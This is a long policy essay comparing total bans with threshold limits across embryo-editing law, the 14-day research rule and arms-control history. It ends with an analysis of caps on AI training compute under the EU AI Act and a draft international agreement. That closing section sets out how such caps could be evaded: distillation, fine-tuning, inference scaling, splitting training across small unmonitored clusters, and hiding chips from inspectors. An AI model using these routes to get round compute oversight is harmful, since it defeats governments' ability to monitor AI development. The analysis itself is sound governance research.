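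The safety condition could keep even eligible couples waiting a long time. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, that a pregnancy cannot be trialled without "an actual pregnancy and a child". If a regulator demanded proof of safety in advance, conditional permission would in practice be a ban. If it accepted good results from laboratory embryos and animals, the first children would bear the remaining risk without having consented.

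In May 2025 three organisations from the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium, twice as long as Lander's group had suggested. In *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine says heritable editing is unsafe and meets no compelling medical need. The organisations also wanted stronger laws, no funding for researchers who ignored the moratorium, and restricted access to the necessary equipment, evidently because He's case had taught them that a statement of disapproval is not enough.

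They also have a commercial interest. The alliance has more than 400 members, many of which develop somatic treatments, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against their products. Cheap embryo editing might also compete with those treatments one day. But they know the technology well, and their main safety concerns match those of scientists who edit embryos in the laboratory.

It is unclear whether the moratorium would end after ten years. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, a joint statement in November 2025 from the same three organisations, says that heritable editing must remain off-limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety over several generations. It asks for safety data from monkeys or other primates first. Macaques take about four years to reach breeding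 age, so following even two generations would use up most of the decade. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeated the call for a moratorium in August and asked for "at least" ten years. The proposal therefore combines conditions with a minimum waiting period, which makes it closer to the academies' position than the word "moratorium" suggests.

### Startups and better editing tools

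The November statement was a response to companies that wanted to make embryo editing a business. Reporters revealed in 2025 that Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive were considering it. Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026)). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, the company the Ezras invested in.

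Origin tests its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, among other cells. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the rider. So far the American ban has done what its supporters would want, because it has limited the company to doing research and openly trying to change the law.

A company could also go abroad. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that relays British and American reporting, says Preventive was considering early research in countries with looser rules, perhaps the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, said the company had no current plans to implant embryos and would publish its results before considering clinical trials. Charo, who co-chaired the 2017 committee, told NPR she is very concerned about "genome-editing tourism". National bans cannot prevent this unless they cover most of the places with capable clinics.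 The 2020 survey found 21 countries with relevant policies but no clear rule on pregnancy, and ten more with no relevant policy.

Darnovsky's doubt about enhancement also has some support. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss the future of reproduction, and Undark found clear interest there in engineering smarter and stronger children as well as preventing disease. Tie says she only wants to help people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks companies in the field are not being honest about their aims.

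Meanwhile, the tools have improved. A base editor changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which makes it less likely to damage a whole chromosome. In June 2026, Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge published a study that used base editing to investigate NANOG, a gene that helps establish the first cell types in an embryo. Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia used base editing on newly fertilised eggs, targeting one gene that affects cholesterol and another involved in carrying oxygen in blood. Both teams found fewer signs of chromosome damage than with older methods, but Hunt reports that both also found mosaicism and off-target changes.

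Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles who took no part in the studies, said that six years earlier she had thought the use of gene editing in human embryos was "a non-starter". She now thinks treating IVF embryos could become possible. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, opposes a ban on laboratory experiments like Egli's but wants at least a temporary moratorium on heritable use, because the same progress is making the technique more realistic.

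In South Africa, the dispute is over what the existing rules mean. The national health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines. It withdrew the section in 2025, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation. The council has said that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act authorised heritable editing as a treatment. But lawyers disagree about whether Section 57 of the Act, which was written to prohibit reproductive cloning, also covers editing.

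A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision. The legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued there that the constitutional right to reproductive freedom should cover heritable editing, which would require the state to justify any restriction. Wits University reports that no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing. South Africa's guidelines would not have changed that, but the episode shows that a few paragraphs about conditions can cause much confusion when the underlying law is unclear.

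### Britain's licensed exception

Britain bans heritable editing but allows another heritable procedure, mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain some DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. In the British procedure, doctors remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's fertilised egg and replace it with nuclear DNA from the parents' fertilised egg. The child gets healthy mitochondria from the donor, and a daughter can pass them on.

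The UK Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015, after years of scientific review and public consultation. A clinic needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the fertility regulator, which must also approve each patient. The HFEA issued the first licence, to a clinic in Newcastle, in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight children. That is a small number for ten years, and nobody knows how the children will fare as adults, but the system gave families access without any known breach of its rules.

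*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* predicted that the exception would probably lead Britain to permit changes to nuclear DNA as well. More than a decade after Parliament's vote, this has not happened. The wording of the law helps, because it authorises specific techniques for a specific group of diseases, and a regulator can refuse permission. The 2017 conditions for gene editing lacked both this specificity and a regulator with the power to refuse.

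The American rider also blocks mitochondrial donation. A doctor from New York carried out a version of it in Mexico, and a boy was born in 2016. The ban did not stop the doctor from using the technique, and it left the FDA with no say in how he did so. One case does not show that many others would follow, but it is some evidence for Charo's worry about tourism.

### The 14-day rule

Britain's limit on embryo research is a threshold ban. Since 1990 scientists have had to stop growing a human embryo 14 days after fertilisation, or earlier if the primitive streak appears. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will form. Many other countries have adopted the same rule.

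The 14-day limit on human embryo research came from a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. She admitted that the number was partly arbitrary, though the committee had not chosen it at random. A clear limit was useful because "everyone can count up to 14", as BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her. An inspector can check the date in a laboratory's records without judging how valuable or dangerous the research is.

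For most of its history, the 14-day rule also barely restricted scientists. HFEA's discussion paper *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022) describes the limit as "in one sense theoretical" when Parliament adopted it, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because their methods fail, according to a June 2026 briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

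Pressure to change the 14-day rule grew once researchers could culture embryos up to the limit. They want to study miscarriage and birth defects that begin in the third and fourth weeks. In November 2024 the UK regulator, the HFEA, recommended a longer limit. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that scientists would apply case by case to go beyond 14 days, up to a maximum of 28. The proposal would combine a new threshold with conditional permission. Only Parliament can make the change, and it has not done so. In early December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* still described the 14-day limit as in force.

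British scientists appear to have obeyed the limit even after it began to interfere with their work, and those who want to loosen it are asking for a new law. The limit's simplicity and a regulator with access to the laboratories have probably both helped. But compliance in the first decades, before the limit interfered with research, was weak evidence of its strength. The same caution applies to the bans on heritable editing, most of which legislatures passed when nobody could edit an embryo well. Those bans will be harder to maintain if base editing becomes reliable.

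Scientists can now also do some of this research without reaching the limit, by growing stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos. The Nuffield Council says these models fall outside the existing British rules. Australia interpreted its embryo law to cover them, which effectively halted the research there. The council wants Parliament to state that the models are not embryos in law, but to prohibit anyone from implanting one in a person or an animal.

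## Do total bans last longer because they are simpler?

Simplicity probably helped the 14-day limit on embryo research last, and a total ban looks even simpler. In war, armies have generally kept to complete bans on weapons better than to rules that allow some uses. But most of the complete bans that governments have accepted were on weapons they did not much want. In peacetime, some numerical limits on weapons that governments wanted have lasted for decades.

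### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

Thomas Schelling (1980), an American economist, asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* how two countries at war could limit the fighting while barely communicating. Applied to bans on weapons, his argument runs:

1. Enemies at war cannot negotiate over every doubtful case.
2. Each side therefore needs a limit that it can trust the other to recognise without discussion.
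3. "None" is a limit of this kind. "Some" is not, because it leaves open how much, where and against whom.
4. Enemies will therefore keep to a total ban more reliably than to a partial one.

Schelling's main example was poison gas, which armies hardly used on the battlefields of the Second World War. The two sides could have allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence. But neither could have guessed which limit the other had in mind, whereas "no gas" was "simple and unambiguous".

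Schelling made the same point about nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s engineers could make them small enough for ground troops, and some strategists wanted to treat the smallest as ordinary artillery. Schelling answered that nuclear weapons came in a continuous range of sizes, so no size stood out as the place to set a limit. He proposed a thought experiment in which several people each write down a limit on nuclear weapons, without consulting each other, and win a prize only if their answers match. He predicted that people who wrote simple limits, such as no use at all, would match others' answers, and that people who wrote more elaborate ones would match few or none.

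A clear limit is also riskier to break. An enemy may tolerate an army using a slightly larger weapon than it used last week, but the first use of a nuclear weapon in a war visibly ends the old understanding, and neither side knows whether they will reach another.

This reasoning supports total bans less directly than it seems. Schelling thought a limit should mark a difference in kind instead of degree, but a limit can do that without being set at zero. The United States gave French forces in Indochina equipment but no troops, which was a partial limit everyone could recognise. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground drew the same kind of line. Schelling was also writing mainly about unspoken limits, whereas governments negotiating a treaty can write down any number they agree on, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with 150 kilotons.

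*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by the two CNAS researchers, Lamberth and Scharre, offers some historical support. They find that complete bans have generally had better compliance in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, and they think a complete ban also does more to stigmatise the weapon. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Clear rules matter more when each side responds this way, because an honest mistake about a vague rule can start a round of retaliation.

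The finding is a judgement about a limited number of very different cases, and Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge an exception. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had complicated rules, yet several worked. Lamberth and Scharre point out that these treaties needed only two parties to agree and limited what countries built in peacetime rather than what they did in battle.

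### Rules, standards and fine print

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles in advance what it forbids, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a duty to drive safely, leaves somebody to judge each case. Both total bans and partial limits can take either form:

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | No antipersonnel mines | No federal money for pathogen research with a "substantial risk" of dangerous results |
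| Partial limit | No underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | No bombing of towns near the front unless the target justifies the danger to civilians |

The bombing example comes from draft rules on air warfare that governments discussed in 1923 but never adopted. Two enemies would rarely agree on whether a target was important enough to bomb. Some of the partial limits that did take effect were also vague, and part of their poor wartime record may be due to that vagueness rather than to their being partial.

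Clear partial rules can fail too. Under the old law of the sea, a submarine had to surface, warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. Commanders understood this rule, but a submarine on the surface was easy to ram or shoot, and Britain armed its merchant ships, so German crews could obey only at great risk.

A total ban can be unclear about what it bans. Lamberth and Scharre note that a "No AI" rule would be less clear than a ban on gas, because people disagree about what counts as AI. Drafters can also put complications into the definition of what is banned. In the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs that scatter smaller bombs, members promise never to use them "under any circumstances". But CNAS points out that the definition excludes a weapon with fewer than ten smaller bombs if each one weighs more than four kilograms, engages a single target, and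 can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Australia made sure the treaty would let it keep an artillery shell that scatters two anti-tank bombs.

The cluster munitions treaty is partly a threshold ban, although it is worded as a total ban. CNAS thinks the simple wording still makes the treaty stronger, and reported in 2022 that no member of the treaty had used cluster munitions.

### Poison gas and the bombing of cities

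In 1899 European governments agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the 1899 declaration covered only projectiles.

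A complete ban would probably not have stopped Germany from using gas in 1915, when every army was desperate to break the stalemate and nobody knew how useful gas would be. The declaration's omission of canisters gave Germany an excuse, but before Ypres Germany had already fired about 21,000 shells filled with chemical irritants at British and Russian troops, with no effect. After Ypres both sides turned to gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered, and they had fired 66 million by the end of the war.

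The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and used almost none of it in battle. Schelling wanted to explain this success. CNAS considers the protocol helpful but not decisive. By then armies knew that gas did not win battles, since it had caused less than 1% of the deaths in the First World War. They also feared retaliation, and Japan did use gas against China, which had none to use in return. The rule and the perceived value of the weapon had both changed since 1915, so comparing the two wars cannot show which change mattered more.

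A more useful comparison is between bombing and gas in the Second World War. Britain and Germany both tried at first to bomb only military targets and spare each other's civilians. But factories, ports and railways stood in or near cities, and bombers were very inaccurate. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had lost their way at night bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides stopped trying to spare civilians. Yet neither used gas against the other's cities, where it could have killed many unprotected people.

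Schelling's argument explains this difference better than military value does, because CNAS judges that bombing civilians achieved little. A crew trying to obey the rules can miss a dockyard and hit a street, but it is much harder to use gas by accident. This is the best evidence that simplicity helped, but it has one weakness. Governments wanted bombers for other purposes and would not have accepted a complete ban on bombing, so they had to settle for a partial limit.

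### Land mines under two kinds of rule

A 1980 agreement restricted the use of land mines without banning them. Armies could lay mines near a town only if there was a military target nearby or they marked the minefield. If they scattered mines by aircraft or artillery, they had to record the location or use mines that deactivated themselves. CNAS calls the result a "miserable failure". Many countries ignored the rules on marking, and some deliberately used mines to hurt civilians. CNAS says there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s.

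A review of the agreement in 1995 and 1996 failed to produce a ban, because a ban required consensus and only 14 governments supported one. Campaigners and sympathetic governments then negotiated separately, and in 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty (also called the Ottawa treaty), which forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the campaign for the ban, reports in *Landmines* (2026) that members have destroyed more than 55 million mines and that 157 of the 162 members say they have no stockpile.

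But the membership changed along with the rule. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the countries that have stayed out. The American government argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Countries that expected to manage without mines were more likely to join.

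Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed that expectation for its neighbours. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, with each withdrawal taking effect six months after notice. All five cited the threat to their security since the invasion, according to UN News (2025). These were the first withdrawals since the treaty took effect in 1999. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

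Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during the war, although the treaty does not allow this. It has since made and used antipersonnel mines, including some dropped from drones.

The ban was as simple in 2025 as it had been in 1997, but these countries wanted mines more than before. The ban's simplicity may even have led some of them to leave. Under the 1980 restrictions, Finland could have laid marked minefields along its border and remained a member, but under the total ban it could lawfully use mines only by withdrawing.

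Still, only five of 166 members left, and all did so openly. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Lebanon joined in May 2026 during an armed conflict, although it had earlier cited its security situation as a reason to stay out. So the ban still has some appeal even for a country at risk.

### Ships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the five main victors of the First World War. Japan could have three tons of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers for every five that Britain or the United States could have, and France and Italy could have 1.75 each. Nobody could have guessed these ratios before the negotiations. The treaty did not provide for inspections, although large warships are hard to build in secret.

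The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited some of the most valuable weapons of its time. In 1930 the naval powers agreed to limit smaller warships as well, after failing to do so in 1927. The 1922 limits lasted only 14 years because of a dispute over how much each country could have. Japan had long resented being allowed a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States, and it walked out of the renewal talks and let the treaty expire in 1936. A total ban would have avoided arguments about ratios, but no naval power would have agreed to scrap its whole battle fleet.

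The missile treaties offer a closer comparison, because the same two countries negotiated limits of both kinds. In 1972, SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. Later treaties set new ceilings, and from 1991 they reduced the totals. By contrast, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

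The INF Treaty lasted about three decades. Evidence emerged in 2012 that Russia had tested forbidden missiles, the United States formally accused it in 2014, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Both countries had also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. In 2022, CNAS still rated the treaties that set numerical ceilings a success. Russia suspended its participation in the last of these, New START, in 2023, and that treaty was due to expire in February 2026.

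The ceilings therefore lasted at least as long as the elimination of a class of missiles, although the two governments could adjust them with each new treaty. Elimination makes cheating easier to prove, because a single forbidden missile is a violation, whereas proving that a country has exceeded a ceiling requires counting all its missiles. But even the INF Treaty depended on range thresholds, since it allowed a missile that could fly 490 kilometres but banned one that could fly 510.

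### A total ban and a secret programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is about as simple as a ban can be, since members may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons at all. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. As it joined the convention, the Soviet Union was building a new generation of biological weapons in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s.

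The ban on biological weapons is a hard case for the argument from simplicity, because clear wording could not make up for the difficulty of detecting violations. Rivals need to know where the line is and to see whether anyone has crossed it. In Schelling's wartime examples they could see this, because soldiers notice a gas attack. But a laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon may look much like one developing a vaccine.

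CNAS nevertheless rates the convention as generally successful, with exceptions. But American compliance is weak evidence of the convention's strength. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, partly because its officials saw little military use for them.

### The rule or the weapon?

The most serious objection to the record of total bans is that they mostly cover weapons few governments want, which are easy to give up under any rule. A government that values a weapon will refuse to ban it or insist on exceptions. CNAS writes that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective, and its list of successes includes bans on weapons on the moon and on bullets that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect. Lamberth and Scharre agree that arms control succeeds most often for weapons of little value.

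The history of submarines fits this objection. Britain proposed banning them altogether at the Washington conference of 1921-22. France and others refused, so governments fell back on rules about how submarines could attack, and those rules failed in the Second World War.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose countries obey 90% of limits on weapons they care little about and 40% of limits on weapons they value, whatever form the limit takes. If nine of ten total bans cover weapons of little value, but only three of ten partial limits do, the results are:

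- total bans: (9 × 90% + 1 × 40%) / 10 = 85% obeyed
- partial limits: (3 × 90% + 7 × 40%) / 10 = 55% obeyed

Total bans would look far better even though their form made no difference.

To separate the two explanations, a historian would want total bans on weapons that governments valued and partial limits on weapons they did not. A few old examples exist. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but the weapon was very effective, and armies used it widely by the end of the twelfth century. The government that took power in Japan in 1603 never outlawed guns, but it controlled who could make them and ordered at most a few hundred each year. Guns almost disappeared from Japanese warfare for about 250 years, mainly because the country had few wars in which to use them.

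In both cases, the value of the weapon appears to have mattered more than the form of the rule. But neither case is a good test of Schelling's argument, which is about rivals, because the popes were giving orders to everyone else's armies and Japan's rulers were controlling guns at home.

Historians could also follow one ban while the value of the weapon changes, as it has with land mines since 2022. So far, the countries with the strongest new reasons to want mines have done most of the damage to the treaty, which supports the selection objection. The most direct evidence would be records of a government that wanted to use a banned weapon but held back to preserve a clear limit. Britain's plans for gas come close. Britain was prepared to use gas against a German invasion, so it saw some value in it, but otherwise kept it as a deterrent.

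The few available cases support only a narrow advantage for total bans. A total ban is easier to keep than a partial one between enemies who can retaliate, if it covers something both can see. Total bans have no clear record of outlasting numerical limits in peacetime, when governments can negotiate and count weapons. Even a simply worded total ban is unlikely to restrain a government that badly wants the weapon and can hide it.

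## Would a limit on training compute keep its meaning?

A fixed limit on training compute would lose its meaning much faster than the older limits on test yield and missile range did, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Governments could lower the limit, but each reduction would make violations easier to hide.

### Why proposals count operations

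Most people who want to restrain AI would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) explains that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so it uses computational resources as "an available proxy". A developer can estimate training compute in advance, and a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

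The usual estimate multiplies the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, by the tokens in its training data, which are words or pieces of words:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

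An inspector can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include both approaches, so a regulator could check one estimate against the other.

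### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model has extra duties but can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The 70-billion-parameter model would not exceed this threshold. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps to identify the general-purpose models that the Act covers.

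The amendments of July 2026 left these duties in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). California and New York have passed laws that also impose duties, but at a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. None of these laws prohibits a training run because of its size.

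A badly placed prohibition could block harmless research or allow a dangerous model, whereas a badly placed threshold that only triggers duties makes some developers do unnecessary paperwork and lets others avoid paperwork they should do. Yet *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

Scher and colleagues' proposal of November 2025 is one of the strictest. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects AI far smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has these limits:

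| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

In the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in writing after seeing its code and data. A parallel draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more lenient, because 30 days without an answer would count as approval unless the agency asks for more time.

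By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better algorithms would make models trained with the same compute more capable. By contrast, the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests barely affected the American weapons programme.

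Scher and colleagues nevertheless cite the 150-kiloton treaty as a precedent, arguing that a numerical cap prevents disputes over vague wording, though the treaty's parties still spent a decade disputing measurements. Inspectors inside a data centre would have much better evidence than seismologists on another continent, but only for the data centres they knew about. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1963 test ban as an example of governments leaving out what they could not verify. They acknowledge that such precedents show that an agreement is feasible, but not that it would work.

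### How fast a fixed limit erodes

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer who stays within a fixed limit can build a model with abilities that would originally have required gᵗ times the limit. That multiple reaches ten after 1 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly factor g | Time until a tenfold loss | Original compute needed to match a 10²⁴ model built three years later |
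|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer obeying the 10²⁴ limit could within three years build a model that, at the start of that period, would have needed more compute than the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

The factor of three comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, the source that most of the literature on compute limits uses. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) also cites later work and gives a range from 3 to 60. The table uses 6 as an example of a rate within that range. Barnett is at MIRI and co-wrote the draft agreement. A fast rate makes that agreement harder to defend, but it also supports his argument that governments should act soon.

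The range is so wide that no government could rely on a single figure. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. If the compute required usually falls by a factor of three each year, that is almost two years of progress at once, and a regulator might have had little warning.

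A limit could slow this erosion, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes this point and notes that some innovations require training large models. Automating AI R&D could speed the erosion up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that improving algorithms is largely ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early.

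The draft agreement also restricts research on better algorithms. These restrictions would have to work extremely well, because Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last for decades. For a fixed limit to weaken by no more than a factor of ten in 20 years, g would have to be at most 10^(1/20), or about 1.12. The compute needed for a given ability could then fall by only about 11% a year, compared with two-thirds or more at present.

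### Lowering the limit

Barnett argues that governments must lower the limit once developers can train dangerous models beneath it. The European Commission can update the EU's threshold without the approval of the full Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). The paper, which proposes a global "pause button," concedes that any fixed threshold would soon be outdated.

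Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto it. This might work for a sudden breakthrough that alarmed both governments. But as algorithms gradually improved, the two governments would have to agree on a new reduction every year or two, and one whose developers were benefiting from the improvements would have a reason to refuse. In the missile regime, a single member's objection blocked a change to the rules on drones.

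The governments could instead agree at the start that the limit would fall automatically by a factor of g each year, but they would have to guess g. If they assumed three and the real figure was six, after three years developers could build models that would originally have needed eight times the intended compute. If they guessed too high, the schedule would soon outlaw harmless models.

Even a perfect guess would not solve the problem of enforcement. A limit of 10²⁴ that fell by a factor of three each year would reach 10²² in about four years. The draft agreement allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training on that many chips would take two years to exceed a limit of 10²⁴, but only about a week to exceed a limit of 10²². Governments would therefore have to monitor much smaller groups of chips as well.

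Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit was lowered. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and think finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

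A search for data centres could miss many chips. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Governments could do much better, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no power to inspect them. But a small data centre looks like any other building, much as a small nuclear test can look like a mining blast.

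### Ways around the count

Developers can also make a model more capable without doing much more training. Running a finished model is called inference, and "reasoning" models often give better answers when they run for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says longer runs can dramatically change the risk a model poses, with no additional training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold law attaches a duty to inference.

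The proposed remedy is to monitor what chips are running. Barnett points out that if dangerous performance takes a lot of inference, only large data centres could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. If less is needed, monitoring becomes much harder, because a frontier model that may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Inspectors would also have to distinguish dangerous tasks from ordinary ones.

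The draft agreement mostly avoids this problem by allowing people to keep running existing models, on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to help create superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research and development.

A small model can also be trained on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. It can then approach the stronger model's abilities with far less training compute. The Commission's guidelines count the compute of the original model too, so that a distilled model doesn't fall outside the rules on general-purpose models just because its own training took little compute. But a regulator has to know where the answers came from, and a developer could collect them from another company's model and mix them with ordinary text. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would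 see the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and might notice this, but nobody would check smaller runs.

Further training of an existing model is another gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Fine-tuning a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would therefore typically take less than 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is half the draft agreement's limit on further training. The limit would stop major rebuilding of existing models but permit most fine-tuning, with approval required above 10²² FLOP.

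The EU is far more permissive. Someone who modifies a model takes on the legal duties of its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. If they cannot estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, they use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. This fallback threshold is about 33 times the limit in the draft agreement, but it only determines who has to comply with the duties.

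Finally, a developer could split a training run across several sites, each too small to attract monitoring. If eight clusters of 16 H100s worked together with no loss of efficiency, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, using chips that cost about $4 million. Real clusters would lose some efficiency by exchanging data over long distances, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for training this way.

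The draft agreement would make such a run illegal because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. It also caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster, which makes it harder to train a large model in pieces. If that is not enough, Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A lower size limit would require inspecting many more owners, and he admits that a competent adversary might disguise the transfers.

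### Yield, missile range and training compute

Of the three proxies, yield was closest to the danger it stood for. It measures the energy of the explosion, and a limit too low for boosting would block the same test in any decade, because physics sets the minimum yield that boosting needs.

Range and payload describe what a missile can do, so they are also closely related to the danger it poses. Changes in technology took years to make both the yield limit and the missile limit outdated.

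Training compute measures the work that went into a model and only indirectly indicates what the model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Training compute also has no known minimum comparable to the one for boosting. Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

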